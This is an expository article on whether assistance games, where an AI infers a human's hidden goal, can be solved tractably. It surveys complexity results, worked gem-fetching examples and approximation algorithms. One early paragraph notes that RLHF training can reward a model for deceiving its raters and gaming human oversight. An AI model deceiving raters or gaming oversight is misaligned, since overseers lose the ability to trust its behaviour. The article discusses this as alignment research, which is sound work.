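# Can cognitive models of goal inference make assistance games tractable?

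## What is an assistance game, and what would it mean to solve one tractably?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of helping. It has two players, a human and an AI assistant, who act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a goal that only the human knows. The assistant has to work out the goal from what the human does and says, and help in the meantime. AI researchers study these games because a solution to one describes how an ideal assistant would behave in that environment. But finding a solution can take an enormous amount of computation. People work out each other's goals all the time with little apparent effort, and cognitive scientists have models of how they might do it. Several research groups have therefore tried to build assistants on those models.

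### Definition and origins

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a definition that later papers have mostly kept. A game consists of:

- a set S of states the world can be in;
- a set Aᴴ of actions for the human and a set Aᴿ of actions for the assistant (the R stands for robot);
- a transition rule T, which gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
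- a set Θ of possible goals, or more generally of "reward parameters", of which one, θ, is the true one;
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which pays both players the same amount;
- a prior P₀, the probability of each starting state and goal, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

At the start, a state and a goal θ are drawn at random from P₀, and only the human sees the goal. At every step both players see the state, act, observe each other's action and collect the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The assistant's policy can depend only on the history of states and actions so far, while the human's can also depend on θ. The best pair of policies maximises the expected value of the discounted sum of rewards, Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ).

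Details vary between papers. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), for instance, the human moves first in each turn and the assistant replies. A goal can also be much more complex than a place to reach. For a programming assistant, θ might be the set of tests that the finished program should pass.

Researchers often fix the human's policy in advance and look only for the assistant's best response to it, which leaves a problem with a single decision-maker. If the assistant could see the human's goal, this would be a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step decisions with uncertain outcomes. Because it can't, the problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the decision-maker sees only part of the state. This particular POMDP is called an assistance POMDP.

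The idea has two origins. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) wanted a general theory of practical helpers, such as a program that guesses which folder a computer user is looking for and offers a shortcut. Their model, which they called a hidden-goal MDP, includes the human's policy in the problem's description, and that policy "need not be optimal in any sense".

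Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were worried about machines with the wrong objective. An existing technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's reward function from their behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is close to optimal. But a robot that watches someone make coffee should learn to get that person coffee, not to seek coffee for itself. Someone making coffee efficiently also teaches the robot poorly, because they never mention where the spare beans are. So Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a second player, who may give up some reward now to inform the assistant. They called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and noted that the hidden-goal MDP can be seen as a special case. Because the two players share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn, so neither has to be specified as a separate objective.

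Later work argued for assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or score a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that this training can reward a model for deceiving its raters. It also gives the model little reason to ask clarifying questions, since the aim is a high rating for each single answer. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the human's true goal and not on what the human thinks of the assistant's last move, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling the human and can gain by asking a question. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes this as removing the incentive to game human oversight, where other methods try to strengthen the oversight, and adds that an assistant unsure of its reward tends to defer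 to people. These are all properties of the ideal game. A real assistant has to estimate the goal using some assumption about how people behave, so its good conduct depends on how accurate that assumption is.

### Four gems

This example slightly simplifies a puzzle from *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024). A person on a grid wants one of four gems: red, yellow, blue or green. Each gem is behind a locked door of the same colour, which needs a key of that colour. The assistant can move around and fetch keys, but doesn't know which gem the person wants.

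The assistant's belief is a probability for each gem, starting at a quarter each. The person then takes one step to the left. To learn from this step, the assistant needs a human model, which is an assumption about how likely each action is under each goal. Suppose the red door is to the left, the yellow door can be reached equally well by going left or straight ahead, and the other two doors are to the right, so someone heading for them would step left only by mistake. The model might then give the probabilities in the third column below.

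| Goal | Belief before | Probability of a step left | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Yellow | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Blue | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Green | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.125 |

Bayes' rule multiplies each belief by the probability of the observed action and then divides by the total, here 0.40, so that the new beliefs sum to one. The third column need not sum to one, because it gives the probability of the same action under four different goals. A second step left, with the same probabilities, would raise red to about 0.73 and leave yellow at 0.18 and the others at about 0.05 each. The numbers in the third column are made up for this example. In the cognitive models they come from planning, with better routes to a goal getting higher probability.

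### Where the work lies

Solving such a game requires inferring the human's goal, choosing an action while still unsure of that goal, and modeling the human accurately. It helps to consider these problems separately because a method that makes one easier may not make the others any easier.

Inference looks easy with four gems, but if the person might want any combination of thirty gems, there are over a billion possible goals. Each goal needs its own entry in the third column, and to fill it in, the assistant has to work out what a sensible person with that goal would do.

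Even when its belief is exactly right, the assistant still has to work out what to do. Suppose that fetching the right key is worth 10 to the pair, fetching a wrong one is worth −4, and the assistant can make only one trip. At the start, a guess has an expected value of 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 4 = −0.5, so the assistant should stay put. After the person steps left, fetching the red key is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3. The assistant could also wait and watch one more step. With probability 0.55 the person goes left again, and the red key is then worth about 6.2. Otherwise the belief shifts towards yellow, and the best available trip is worth only about 0.7. Waiting therefore has an expected value of about 3.7, so it is better than fetching the red key now if the delay reduces that value by less than 0.7.

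This calculation covered only one step ahead and grouped together all the person's possible actions other than going left. A full solution also has to account for waiting longer and for actions taken mainly to gain information. If each player has five possible moves, there are 25 combinations per turn and about 95 trillion possible histories after ten turns. In the worst case, the best action now depends on what the assistant would do in a great many of these histories.

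The human model poses a different kind of difficulty, because we mostly lack knowledge about people, and only partly computing time. Suppose this person tends to wander about before setting off, so that a first step left has probability 0.4 whatever the goal. The step then gives no information about the goal. The correct belief is still a quarter for each gem, and an assistant that fetches the red key has an expected loss of 0.5. Fern and colleagues list the lack of an accurate model of the person as one of two main obstacles to their approach, the other being the computation. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, recall many conversations with engineers who wanted the latest model of human behaviour in a form ready to plug in, and had to be told that there isn't one.

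### Senses of "tractable"

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the input. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves every instance of it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes membership in P as the accepted standard for feasibility, and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, as the traditional standard for intractability. For n = 100, a machine that performs a billion steps a second would take a millisecond to perform n³ steps and about 40 trillion years to perform 2ⁿ.

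NP is the class of problems whose correct answers we can check quickly, whether or not we can find them quickly. Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a long time to complete but only a glance to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Many problems about games and planning under uncertainty are in this class. A plan for such a problem has to include a response to everything that might happen, so it can be exponentially long, and there may be no short solution to check. Finding the best assistant is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class. PSPACE contains NP, which in turn contains P. Nobody has proved that the three differ,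 though most computer scientists expect they do.

These labels describe the worst case. Mole gives the example of Tetris, where certain questions about the best play are provably hard in this sense. The proof uses sequences of blocks built to encode logic problems, and it shows very little about the random sequences that players actually get. So a proof that assistance games are hard does not rule out solving them tractably in several other senses.

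On the strictest reading of "tractably", the algorithm has to be fast on every input, and no algorithm for the exact problem can be if PSPACE is larger than P. An alternative is to accept a solution that is less than optimal. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a simpler game with many rounds, in which the human and the assistant each make one move per round and the goal may change between rounds. Their algorithms run in polynomial time, and over enough rounds the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in NP.

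A weaker requirement is that the algorithm be fast on a restricted class of inputs. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a class of games in which a single well-chosen human action is enough to identify the goal, and a short calculation solves these games exactly. A related notion is fixed-parameter tractability, which complexity theorists use for problems that are hard in general but quick to solve when certain features of the input, such as the number of candidate goals, stay small. Such results are useful only to the extent that real situations fall within the restricted class, which is an empirical question.

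In the weakest sense, a method is tractable if it is fast enough and good enough in some domain that somebody cares about. Laidlaw and colleagues use the word this way. They trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and it significantly reduced the number of actions people needed. In their abstract, they describe the underlying decision problems as intractable, which is true in the worst case, and assistance games as a tractable framework, which is true in Minecraft. An experiment like this can't establish how well the method would work in another domain.

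### The puzzle

People appear to solve a good part of this problem constantly. Suppose a friend gets up from the couch and walks to the kitchen, perhaps for a snack or to make tea. If the friend then opens the fridge, a snack becomes the better guess. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), who give this example in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, note that people make such guesses after a few moments of watching, although the range of possible goals is practically endless. A leading account of this ability is the inverse planning model in Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). In this model, an observer considers which goals would make the observed actions a sensible plan and weighs them by Bayes' rule, much as in the table above.

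In *Intentional communication* (2011), van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues reported that finding the most probable combination of goals under this model is NP-hard if the inputs are unrestricted, and proved the same for a variant in which the actions are meant to communicate. In *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, Kwisthout and van Rooij describe a "tractability paradox" in which people do well quickly in situations of real-world complexity, while the best models of how they do it need an unrealistic amount of time on anything but toy problems.

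*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) was an early proposal to solve assistance games with the help of such cognitive models. Whether that can work depends a good deal on how the paradox resolves. Perhaps goal inference is easy in everyday situations because few goals are plausible or one stands out, and an assistant in the same situations could exploit that too. Or perhaps people don't do the computation in the models at all, in which case a model could predict human judgments very well and still not help in finding a fast algorithm. Even with a complete account of how people infer goals, the assistant would still have to decide how to act, for example whether to fetch the red key now or wait for another step.

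## How hard is it to compute the best assistant exactly?

An assistance game has two players who know different things, and planning for such players can be extremely hard. The general model is the decentralised POMDP, in which several agents share a reward but each sees only its own observations. A solution gives each agent a policy that maps its history of observations to an action. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for two agents and a limited number of steps. NEXP contains the problems whose answers a computer can check in exponential time, and it is provably larger than P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore solve the general problem, even if P equals NP. Exact algorithms most likely need doubly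 exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a problem of size n.

The proof uses a puzzle about covering a huge square grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. The environment draws two positions at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its position, and both lose reward if the two tiles could not belong to the same correct tiling. Neither agent knows which position the other saw, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they agreed on a complete tiling beforehand. For a grid about a billion squares wide, the environment needs only 120 steps to show both positions, one binary digit at a time, but the agents' plan has to specify a tile for each of about a billion billion squares.

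### From two players to one

In an assistance game, the human's only private information is the goal, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker, a hypothetical coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not the goal. At each step the coordinator gives the assistant an action and the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible goal. In the four-gem example, the rule might be to step left for red or yellow and right for blue or green. The human takes the action the rule assigns to the true goal. Everyone knows the rule, so a step left eliminates blue and green. A second rule can then separate red from yellow.

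The new POMDP has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of a world state and a goal. In a general decentralised POMDP, the coordinator would also have to track what each agent has privately observed, and the number of possible private histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. For assistance games, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deduced that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a general account of this reduction in complexity. The complexity rises from PSPACE to NEXP because the agents have no common belief, and communication that makes all observations public prevents this rise. In an assistance game, the human can work out what the assistant believes, so the two can already plan from a common belief.

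Having fewer states comes with a much larger set of actions, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned. Each of the coordinator's actions combines a move for the assistant with a rule that gives the human's action for each goal, so there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| possibilities. With five human actions, there are 5⁴ = 625 rules for four goals and 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, for twenty. These counts are for one step, before any looking ahead. The solution also assumes that the human and the assistant could agree on all their rules before the human learns the goal, which a person and a newly installed assistant can't do.

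Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid listing the rules. A Bellman update is the step in a planning algorithm that computes the value of acting now from the values of later situations. The algorithm starts at the end of the game and works backwards, building conditional plans for the assistant, such as "fetch the red key, then follow plan A if the human goes left and plan B if the human goes right". By the time it evaluates such a plan, it has already worked out what the assistant would do after each human action. It can therefore compute the value of each action to a human with goal θ:

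Q(s, θ, aᴴ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) × V(s′, θ; aᴴ)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V is the value, under goal θ, of the plan the assistant follows after seeing aᴴ. For a given assistant plan, the best action for someone who wants the red gem does not depend on what they would do if they wanted the blue one, so the algorithm can pick the human's action for each goal separately.

| Possible goals | Rules to consider, with 5 human actions | Values to compute after the change |
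|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 10 |
| 4 | 625 | 20 |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 100 |

Malik and colleagues proved that the changed update still finds an optimal assistant and reduces the computation in each step of the algorithm by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|. Their main assumption is that the human knows both the state and the goal. The human chooses actions according to the values Q, which take into account how the assistant will respond, but need not always choose the best action. A Boltzmann-rational human, for example, chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where a higher β makes the best action more likely. In the original reduction, the assistant's policy was optimal only for a perfectly rational human.

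They tested the method on a cooking game in which the assistant doesn't know which recipe the human wants and each player can prepare one ingredient per turn. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard algorithm took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11, about 3,500 times faster. With four recipes, the standard algorithm ran out of memory, while the new one solved the game with six in 0.3 seconds. They also built the change into approximate planners, and the largest game they solved had about 10¹⁰ states. But the number of goals was still small. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, all assistance games solved before theirs had fewer than 20 goals.

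The number of conditional plans is still exponential in the number of human actions, because each plan has to include a follow-up to every human action. If both players have five actions, there are 5 plans for the last step, 15,625 for the last two steps and about 4.7 × 10²¹ for the last three. The algorithm can discard plans that are never the best at any belief, but it has to consider a great many plans first. This fits Malik and colleagues' observation that adding ingredients, which also adds actions, slowed the exact algorithms much more than adding recipes did.

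The assumption that the human acts to teach the assistant their goal also matters. In one of the solved games, a human who wants a sandwich signals this by doing nothing for a turn, since a human who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes. In simulations, pairs in which the human signalled like this made the right recipe more than 90% of the time. When the human acted as if alone, pairs succeeded about 70% of the time with a rational human and 40% with an error-prone one. A very preliminary pilot study gave some support to the idea that people do teach a robot in this way. If they don't, the efficient algorithm finds the best assistant for users who behave differently from real ones.

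### With the human's policy fixed

Fixing the human's policy in advance turns the assistance game into the assistance POMDP. Fern and colleagues describe it as a collection of MDPs with the same states, one for each goal. The assistant faces one of these MDPs, chosen at random, without knowing which. It observes everything except the goal, which stays the same until the end. Each MDP is easy to solve on its own, so we might expect the collection to be much easier than a POMDP whose hidden state can change at every step.

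In the worst case, computing the best assistant exactly is no easier than solving a general POMDP, according to Theorem 1 of Fern and colleagues. It is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any policy for a given assistance POMDP can reach a target reward on average, within a number of steps at most proportional to the size of the POMDP's description. This holds even if the world is deterministic, meaning that every action has exactly one possible result. That is surprising, because general POMDPs are only NP-complete when they are deterministic. But the human in an assistance POMDP can act at random even when the world is deterministic, which provides all the randomness the hardness proof needs.

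Half of the proof is short. Every assistance POMDP is a POMDP, and the same question about POMDPs is in PSPACE. For the other half, Fern and colleagues start from a problem that is known to be PSPACE-complete, which is to decide whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. A small formula of this kind is:

For every x₁ there is an x₂ such that (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂).

Each variable is true or false, and each bracket is called a clause. The formula is true, since we can always set x₂ to the opposite of x₁. Longer formulas alternate in the same way, as in "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that for every x₃ there is an x₄". Deciding whether such a formula is true is like deciding whether a player can always win a game in which they and an opponent take turns setting the variables.

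Fern and colleagues turn the formula into an assistance problem as follows:

- The possible goals are the clauses. The human secretly picks one, with equal probability for each.
- The human sets the "for every" variables by tossing a coin, whatever the goal.
- The assistant sets the "there is" variables, after seeing all the earlier values.
- When every variable has a value, the pair receives a reward of 1 if the secret clause is true and 0 if it is false.

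In the example, an assistant that always sets x₂ to the opposite of x₁ makes both clauses true, so it earns 1 every time without knowing the goal. If the clauses are instead (x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or not x₂), the formula is false, because no value of x₂ satisfies both clauses when x₁ is false. The assistant earns 1 when the coin makes x₁ true, but otherwise it has to guess which clause the human picked and is right half the time. Its expected reward is therefore 0.75, compared with 1 if it knew the goal.

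In general, the assistant can be certain of the reward only if it has a way to make every clause true however the coins fall, which is what it means for the formula to be true. The visible state includes whether the secret clause is true yet, but this doesn't help, because once the clause is true the reward is guaranteed, and until then the assistant has to plan for every clause that is still false. So a fast algorithm for deciding whether the best assistant earns 1 would also quickly decide every quantified formula, and therefore every problem in PSPACE.

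This proof depends on a difference in reward that can be tiny. If a formula has 100 clauses and 20 coin tosses, it may be false only because one clause fails under one sequence of tosses. The best assistant then fails about once in 100 million games. No user would mind that, so this construction alone does not rule out a fast algorithm for a nearly perfect assistant.

Fern and colleagues call these instances "quite pathological compared to those that are likely to arise in realistic assistant domains". The human's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until the end of the episode, when it is too late to use the information. In the table for the four gems, every probability in the third column would be 0.5, so applying Bayes' rule would not change the assistant's belief. A Boltzmann-rational human would act like this only if β were zero.

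For the prospects of cognitive models, this has two consequences. In these instances there is nothing to infer from the human's behaviour, and all the difficulty is in deciding how to act under an uncertainty that won't go away. Even a perfect model of how people read each other's goals would be no help. But the theorem also tells us little about helping someone who visibly pursues a goal, which is the situation the cognitive models are about. (Inferring a goal can be hard in its own right, for different reasons.)

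### When the human's actions do carry information

Researchers have studied almost the same structure, without an assistant, under the name "latent MDP". In a latent MDP, one of M known MDPs is picked at random at the start, and the decision-maker is never told which. An assistance POMDP fits this description, with one MDP for each goal, if we count the human's latest action as part of the state. However, work on latent MDPs often lets the decision-maker see its rewards, which could reveal the goal in an assistance game.

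*RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) reports that exact planning is PSPACE-hard here too, but that approximate planning is feasible when there are few MDPs, in our case one for each goal. One method spreads a grid of points over the possible beliefs and plans only for those points. Its running time is exponential in the number of MDPs but not in the number of states, actions or steps. With a grid spacing of 0.1, it needs very roughly 10⁴ points for four goals and 10²⁰ for twenty. The method is therefore feasible for the four gems, but far from feasible if the person might want any combination of thirty gems.

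The problem gets harder if the assistant also has to learn how the world and the human behave. Kwon and colleagues proved that some latent MDPs take on the order of (SA/M)ᴹ episodes to learn, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and M the number of MDPs. For 100 states, five actions and four MDPs, this comes to more than 200 million. Their example works like a combination lock, where a wrong sequence of actions earns no reward and gives no hint about the right one. The tractability result in *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (2024) assumes that M is a constant. Kwon and colleagues also found that the number of episodes becomes manageable if the decision-maker learns at the end of each episode which MDP it was in. Many assistants would learn this, since a user who has opened a folder has shown which folder they were looking for.

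If the instances of Fern and colleagues are hard because the human's actions carry no information about the goal, then informative actions should make planning easier. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) studied a strong version of this condition in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*. They call a latent MDP δ-separated if, in every state and after every action, the probabilities of what happens next differ by at least δ between any two of the MDPs. For an assistant, this would mean that every human action helps distinguish between every pair of goals. The four gems example doesn't satisfy this condition, because someone heading for the blue door and someone heading for the green one may walk the same way for a while.

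Under this condition, about 2 ln(M/ε)/δ² steps of observation are enough to identify the right MDP with an error probability of at most ε. With 20 goals, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, this is about 61 steps. The planning algorithm of Chen and colleagues plans over every possible history up to that point, then treats the most likely MDP as the true one. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the input size but much more slowly than an exponential. The algorithm is still useless for a problem with 100 states and five actions, where the bound for those 61 steps exceeds 10¹⁶⁰.

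Chen and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better on every δ-separated problem, assuming that 3SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. They also proved that P = NP if a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best achievable reward, even if its running time may grow as the permitted error and δ shrink. So neither informative actions nor a tolerance for small errors makes the problem easy in the worst case. Their lower bounds again use short episodes, which end at about the time the evidence would become conclusive. These problems are hard because the assistant must decide how to act before the goal is clear.

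A condition on single observations leads to a similar result. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, call a POMDP ρ-decodable if a guess based on the latest observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the hidden state. They give a quasi-polynomial algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy when ρ is fixed. An assistant that sees the whole world and picks one of m goals at random is right with probability 1/m, so every assistance POMDP satisfies the condition with ρ = 1/m. But the exponent in the running time is proportional to 1/ρ, which here is the number of goals, so this guarantee is also useful only when the list of goals is short.

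Another way to change the problem is to drop the prior over goals and judge the assistant by the goal it serves worst. According to *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026), planning for the worst of several MDPs is also PSPACE-complete, but it is NP-complete when everything is deterministic. For an assistant, that would require a human whose next action follows with certainty from the goal and the state. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) shows that if part of the world is hidden as well, even approximating the best worst-case reward is PSPACE-complete. All of these results are for a limited number of steps. Bovy and colleagues note that for general POMDPs with discounted rewards and no last step, it is undecidable whether a policy can reach a given reward, so no algorithm answers that question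 correctly in every case.

### Worst cases and ordinary ones

Theorem 1, like the proof about Tetris, concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show whether ordinary helping is hard or easy. The known hard cases are strange because strange cases are convenient to analyse, and there may be hard cases among the ordinary ones that nobody has had a reason to write down. Some of the hardness survives even when Chen and colleagues remove the most obvious oddity from the construction of Fern and colleagues. To show that helping is tractable in ordinary situations, one has to say what structure they have and then prove or measure how much easier it makes the problem. Fern and colleagues went on to do this for a restricted class of problems, in which the person is competent without help and accepts an assistant's action whenever it is useful.

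## How much easier is helping when the human's actions reveal the goal?

Fern and colleagues name three features of the general problem that make helping hard. A person may act so badly when left alone that their actions give little evidence about the goal. They may ignore help that would have been useful. And the assistant may leave them worse off than if it had done nothing. A helper-action MDP is an assistance POMDP without these features.

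### Offers the person can refuse for free

In a helper-action MDP, every human action has a matching helper action that makes it easier. Suppose a person is crossing a building in which they have to open a door before each step, and an assistant can open one door for them in advance. At every step:

1. The assistant chooses a helper action, such as opening the door on the left.
2. If going left is acceptable to the person, meaning that they consider it a good way to reach their goal, they go left and the pair receives a reward of 1.
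3. If not, the person takes some other action that is acceptable to them, and the reward is 0.

The offer has no other effect on the world. The model includes no reward for reaching the goal, on the assumption that the person will get there anyway. Autocomplete is roughly like this, since a wrong suggestion disappears when the user keeps typing.

An assistant that knew the goal would earn a reward of 1 at every step, so an assistant's regret is the number of its offers that the person rejects.

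Finding the best assistant exactly is still PSPACE-complete (Theorem 2). The proof reuses the formula game from Theorem 1, but the coin tosses now come from the environment instead of the human. The human accepts every value the assistant proposes for a variable, except that they reject the last one if their secret clause is false. In these instances, even a careless assistant has at most one proposal rejected per game, and the hard part is deciding whether the best assistant would ever have one rejected.

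### Each rejection halves what is left

Fern and colleagues analyse a rule they call the coarsened-posterior heuristic. It keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the person has done so far. For each possible offer, it adds up the prior probabilities of the listed goals for which the offer would be acceptable, and it chooses the offer with the largest total. The rule is coarse because it ignores how well each remaining goal explains the person's actions. It is also short-sighted because it evaluates only the next offer.

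To see why it works, suppose the listed goals have total prior probability M. The assistant offers action a, and the person rejects it and does b instead. Let A be the total probability of the listed goals for which a is acceptable, and B the same total for b. Since the assistant chose a by the rule, A is at least as large as B.

- If A is at least half of M, every goal counted in A now leaves the list, because a person with one of those goals would have accepted. The remaining goals have a total probability of at most M/2.
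- If A is less than half of M, so is B. Only goals counted in B can stay on the list, because the person did b. The remaining goals again have a total of less than M/2.

Either way, a rejection at least halves the probability on the list, so after n rejections it is at most 2⁻ⁿ. The true goal g never leaves the list. Its prior probability P(g) is therefore at most 2⁻ⁿ too, which means that n is at most log₂(1/P(g)). Averaging this over all goals gives Theorem 3:

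expected regret ≤ Σ P(g) log₂(1/P(g))

The right-hand side is the entropy of the prior, which measures uncertainty in bits. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) describes this as satisfying because the person would have to convey that much information to communicate the goal anyway.

With eight equally likely goals, the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the person rejects at most three offers. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the task or the number of states and actions.

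In some problems no rule can do much better (Theorem 4). Suppose the eight goals are folders that the user reaches by choosing between two subfolders three times. Whatever rule the assistant follows, it has a 50% chance of guessing wrong at each level, so the user rejects 1.5 guesses on average. In general the lower bound is half the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals. Fern and colleagues leave the gap between the two bounds as an open problem.

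### What a good prior is worth

The assistant rarely knows the true prior P. If it uses another distribution P′ in its place, the bound becomes the entropy of P plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to P′ (Theorem 5):

KL(P ‖ P′) = Σ P(g) log₂(P(g)/P′(g))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as P′ gives less probability to goals people actually have. Suppose the eight goals are equally likely, but the assistant gives one of them a probability of 0.93 and the others 0.01 each. The divergence is about 2.8, which raises the bound from 3 rejections to 5.8. If P′ gives some real goal a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee. An assistant that knows nothing about the prior can treat all goals as equally likely, and the number of rejections will never exceed log₂ of the number of goals (Theorem 6).

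For the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses in the Minecraft experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, that logarithm is about 1,329. If building a house satisfied the assumptions of a helper-action MDP, an assistant with no idea what people like to build might have more than a thousand offers rejected. But people don't build random arrangements of blocks. An accurate prior with an entropy of 20 bits, about as uncertain as an even choice among a million houses, would lower the bound to 20. The theorem limits the number of rejections but not the computing time. The rule still has to add up probabilities over every goal on the list, and 10⁴⁰⁰ houses are too many to go through one at a time.

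### Where the remaining difficulty comes from

The coarsened-posterior rule is exactly optimal if the person has only one acceptable action in each situation (Theorem 7). They will then do the same thing whatever the assistant offers, so an offer can't influence what happens next or what the assistant learns from it. The assistant therefore only needs to maximise the chance that the person accepts, which the rule does. But if two routes are equally good, an offer can tip the person towards one of them, and an assistant might use this to steer them to a place where their next step would reveal more about their goal.

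| Acceptable actions in each situation | World | Aim | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | Random | Best expected reward | PSPACE-complete (Theorem 2) |
| One | Random | Best expected reward | The simple rule is optimal (Theorem 7) |
| One | Deterministic | Fewest rejections in the worst case | Polynomial time (Theorem 8) |
| At most a fixed number k | Deterministic | Fewest rejections in the worst case | NP-complete (Theorem 9) |

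The algorithm behind Theorem 8 represents the person's routes to all the goals as a tree and computes the tree's rank. A leaf has rank 0. A branching point takes the highest rank among its branches, plus one if two branches tie for the highest. The folder tree with eight leaves has rank 3, so three rejections are unavoidable in the worst case. If the eight goals are rooms off one long corridor, the rank is 1. The assistant keeps offering the next stretch of corridor, and the person rejects an offer only once, when they turn into their room. The shape of the environment can therefore matter much more than the number of goals. In Fern and Tadepalli's example of a small grid of rooms with doors, the best policy from one corner has a worst case of one rejection, but opening the door to the right first raises it to two.

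These theorems assume that the person never makes a mistake. If someone who wants the red gem absent-mindedly takes a step that is acceptable only for the blue one, the assistant permanently removes red from its list of possible goals. A Boltzmann-rational human might take any action under any goal, so this rule would never eliminate a goal. Fern and colleagues report no comparable guarantee for the general problem.

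*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) considers a simple model in which a person chooses repeatedly among several options, and an assistant sees the choices but not the rewards. Even if the person makes mistakes, as long as they pick the best option more often than any other, some policy for the assistant keeps total regret finite however long the game lasts. Someone who has to learn the best option from rewards can't achieve this, because their regret grows at least logarithmically with time.

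### Acting as if the goal were about to be revealed

For the general problem, Fern and colleagues use the full posterior and a rule known as Q_MDP, which *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) traces to work by Littman and others in 1995. First, the assistant works out Q_g(s, a) for each goal g. This is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible for someone known to have that goal. It then averages these values over its belief b and picks the action with the highest average:

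Q(b, a) = Σ b(g) Q_g(s, a)

This requires solving one ordinary MDP per goal, so the computation grows linearly with the number of goals, rather than exponentially as it does with a grid of beliefs.

The average is correct only if the assistant will learn the goal right after its next action. In the four-gem example, the assistant assigns red a probability of 0.5 after the person's first step to the left, and its one trip is worth 10 with the right key and −4 with a wrong one. Suppose each turn of delay subtracts 0.2, and the assistant can also ask which gem the person wants. Asking subtracts a further 1 and always gets a truthful answer.

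| Action now | Value if the assistant chooses a key next turn | Value according to Q_MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the red key | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Wait and watch one more step | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Ask | 8.8 | 8.8 |

Asking is clearly best, but an assistant using Q_MDP waits. Q_MDP values each action as if the goal will be known next turn whether or not the assistant asks, so asking only adds a penalty. This is true for every belief and every penalty above zero, so Q_MDP never accepts a penalty to gain information. The assistant will wait again next turn, and it fetches the red key only once its belief in red exceeds about 0.986. If the probabilities stayed the same at every step, reaching that threshold would take seven steps to the left.

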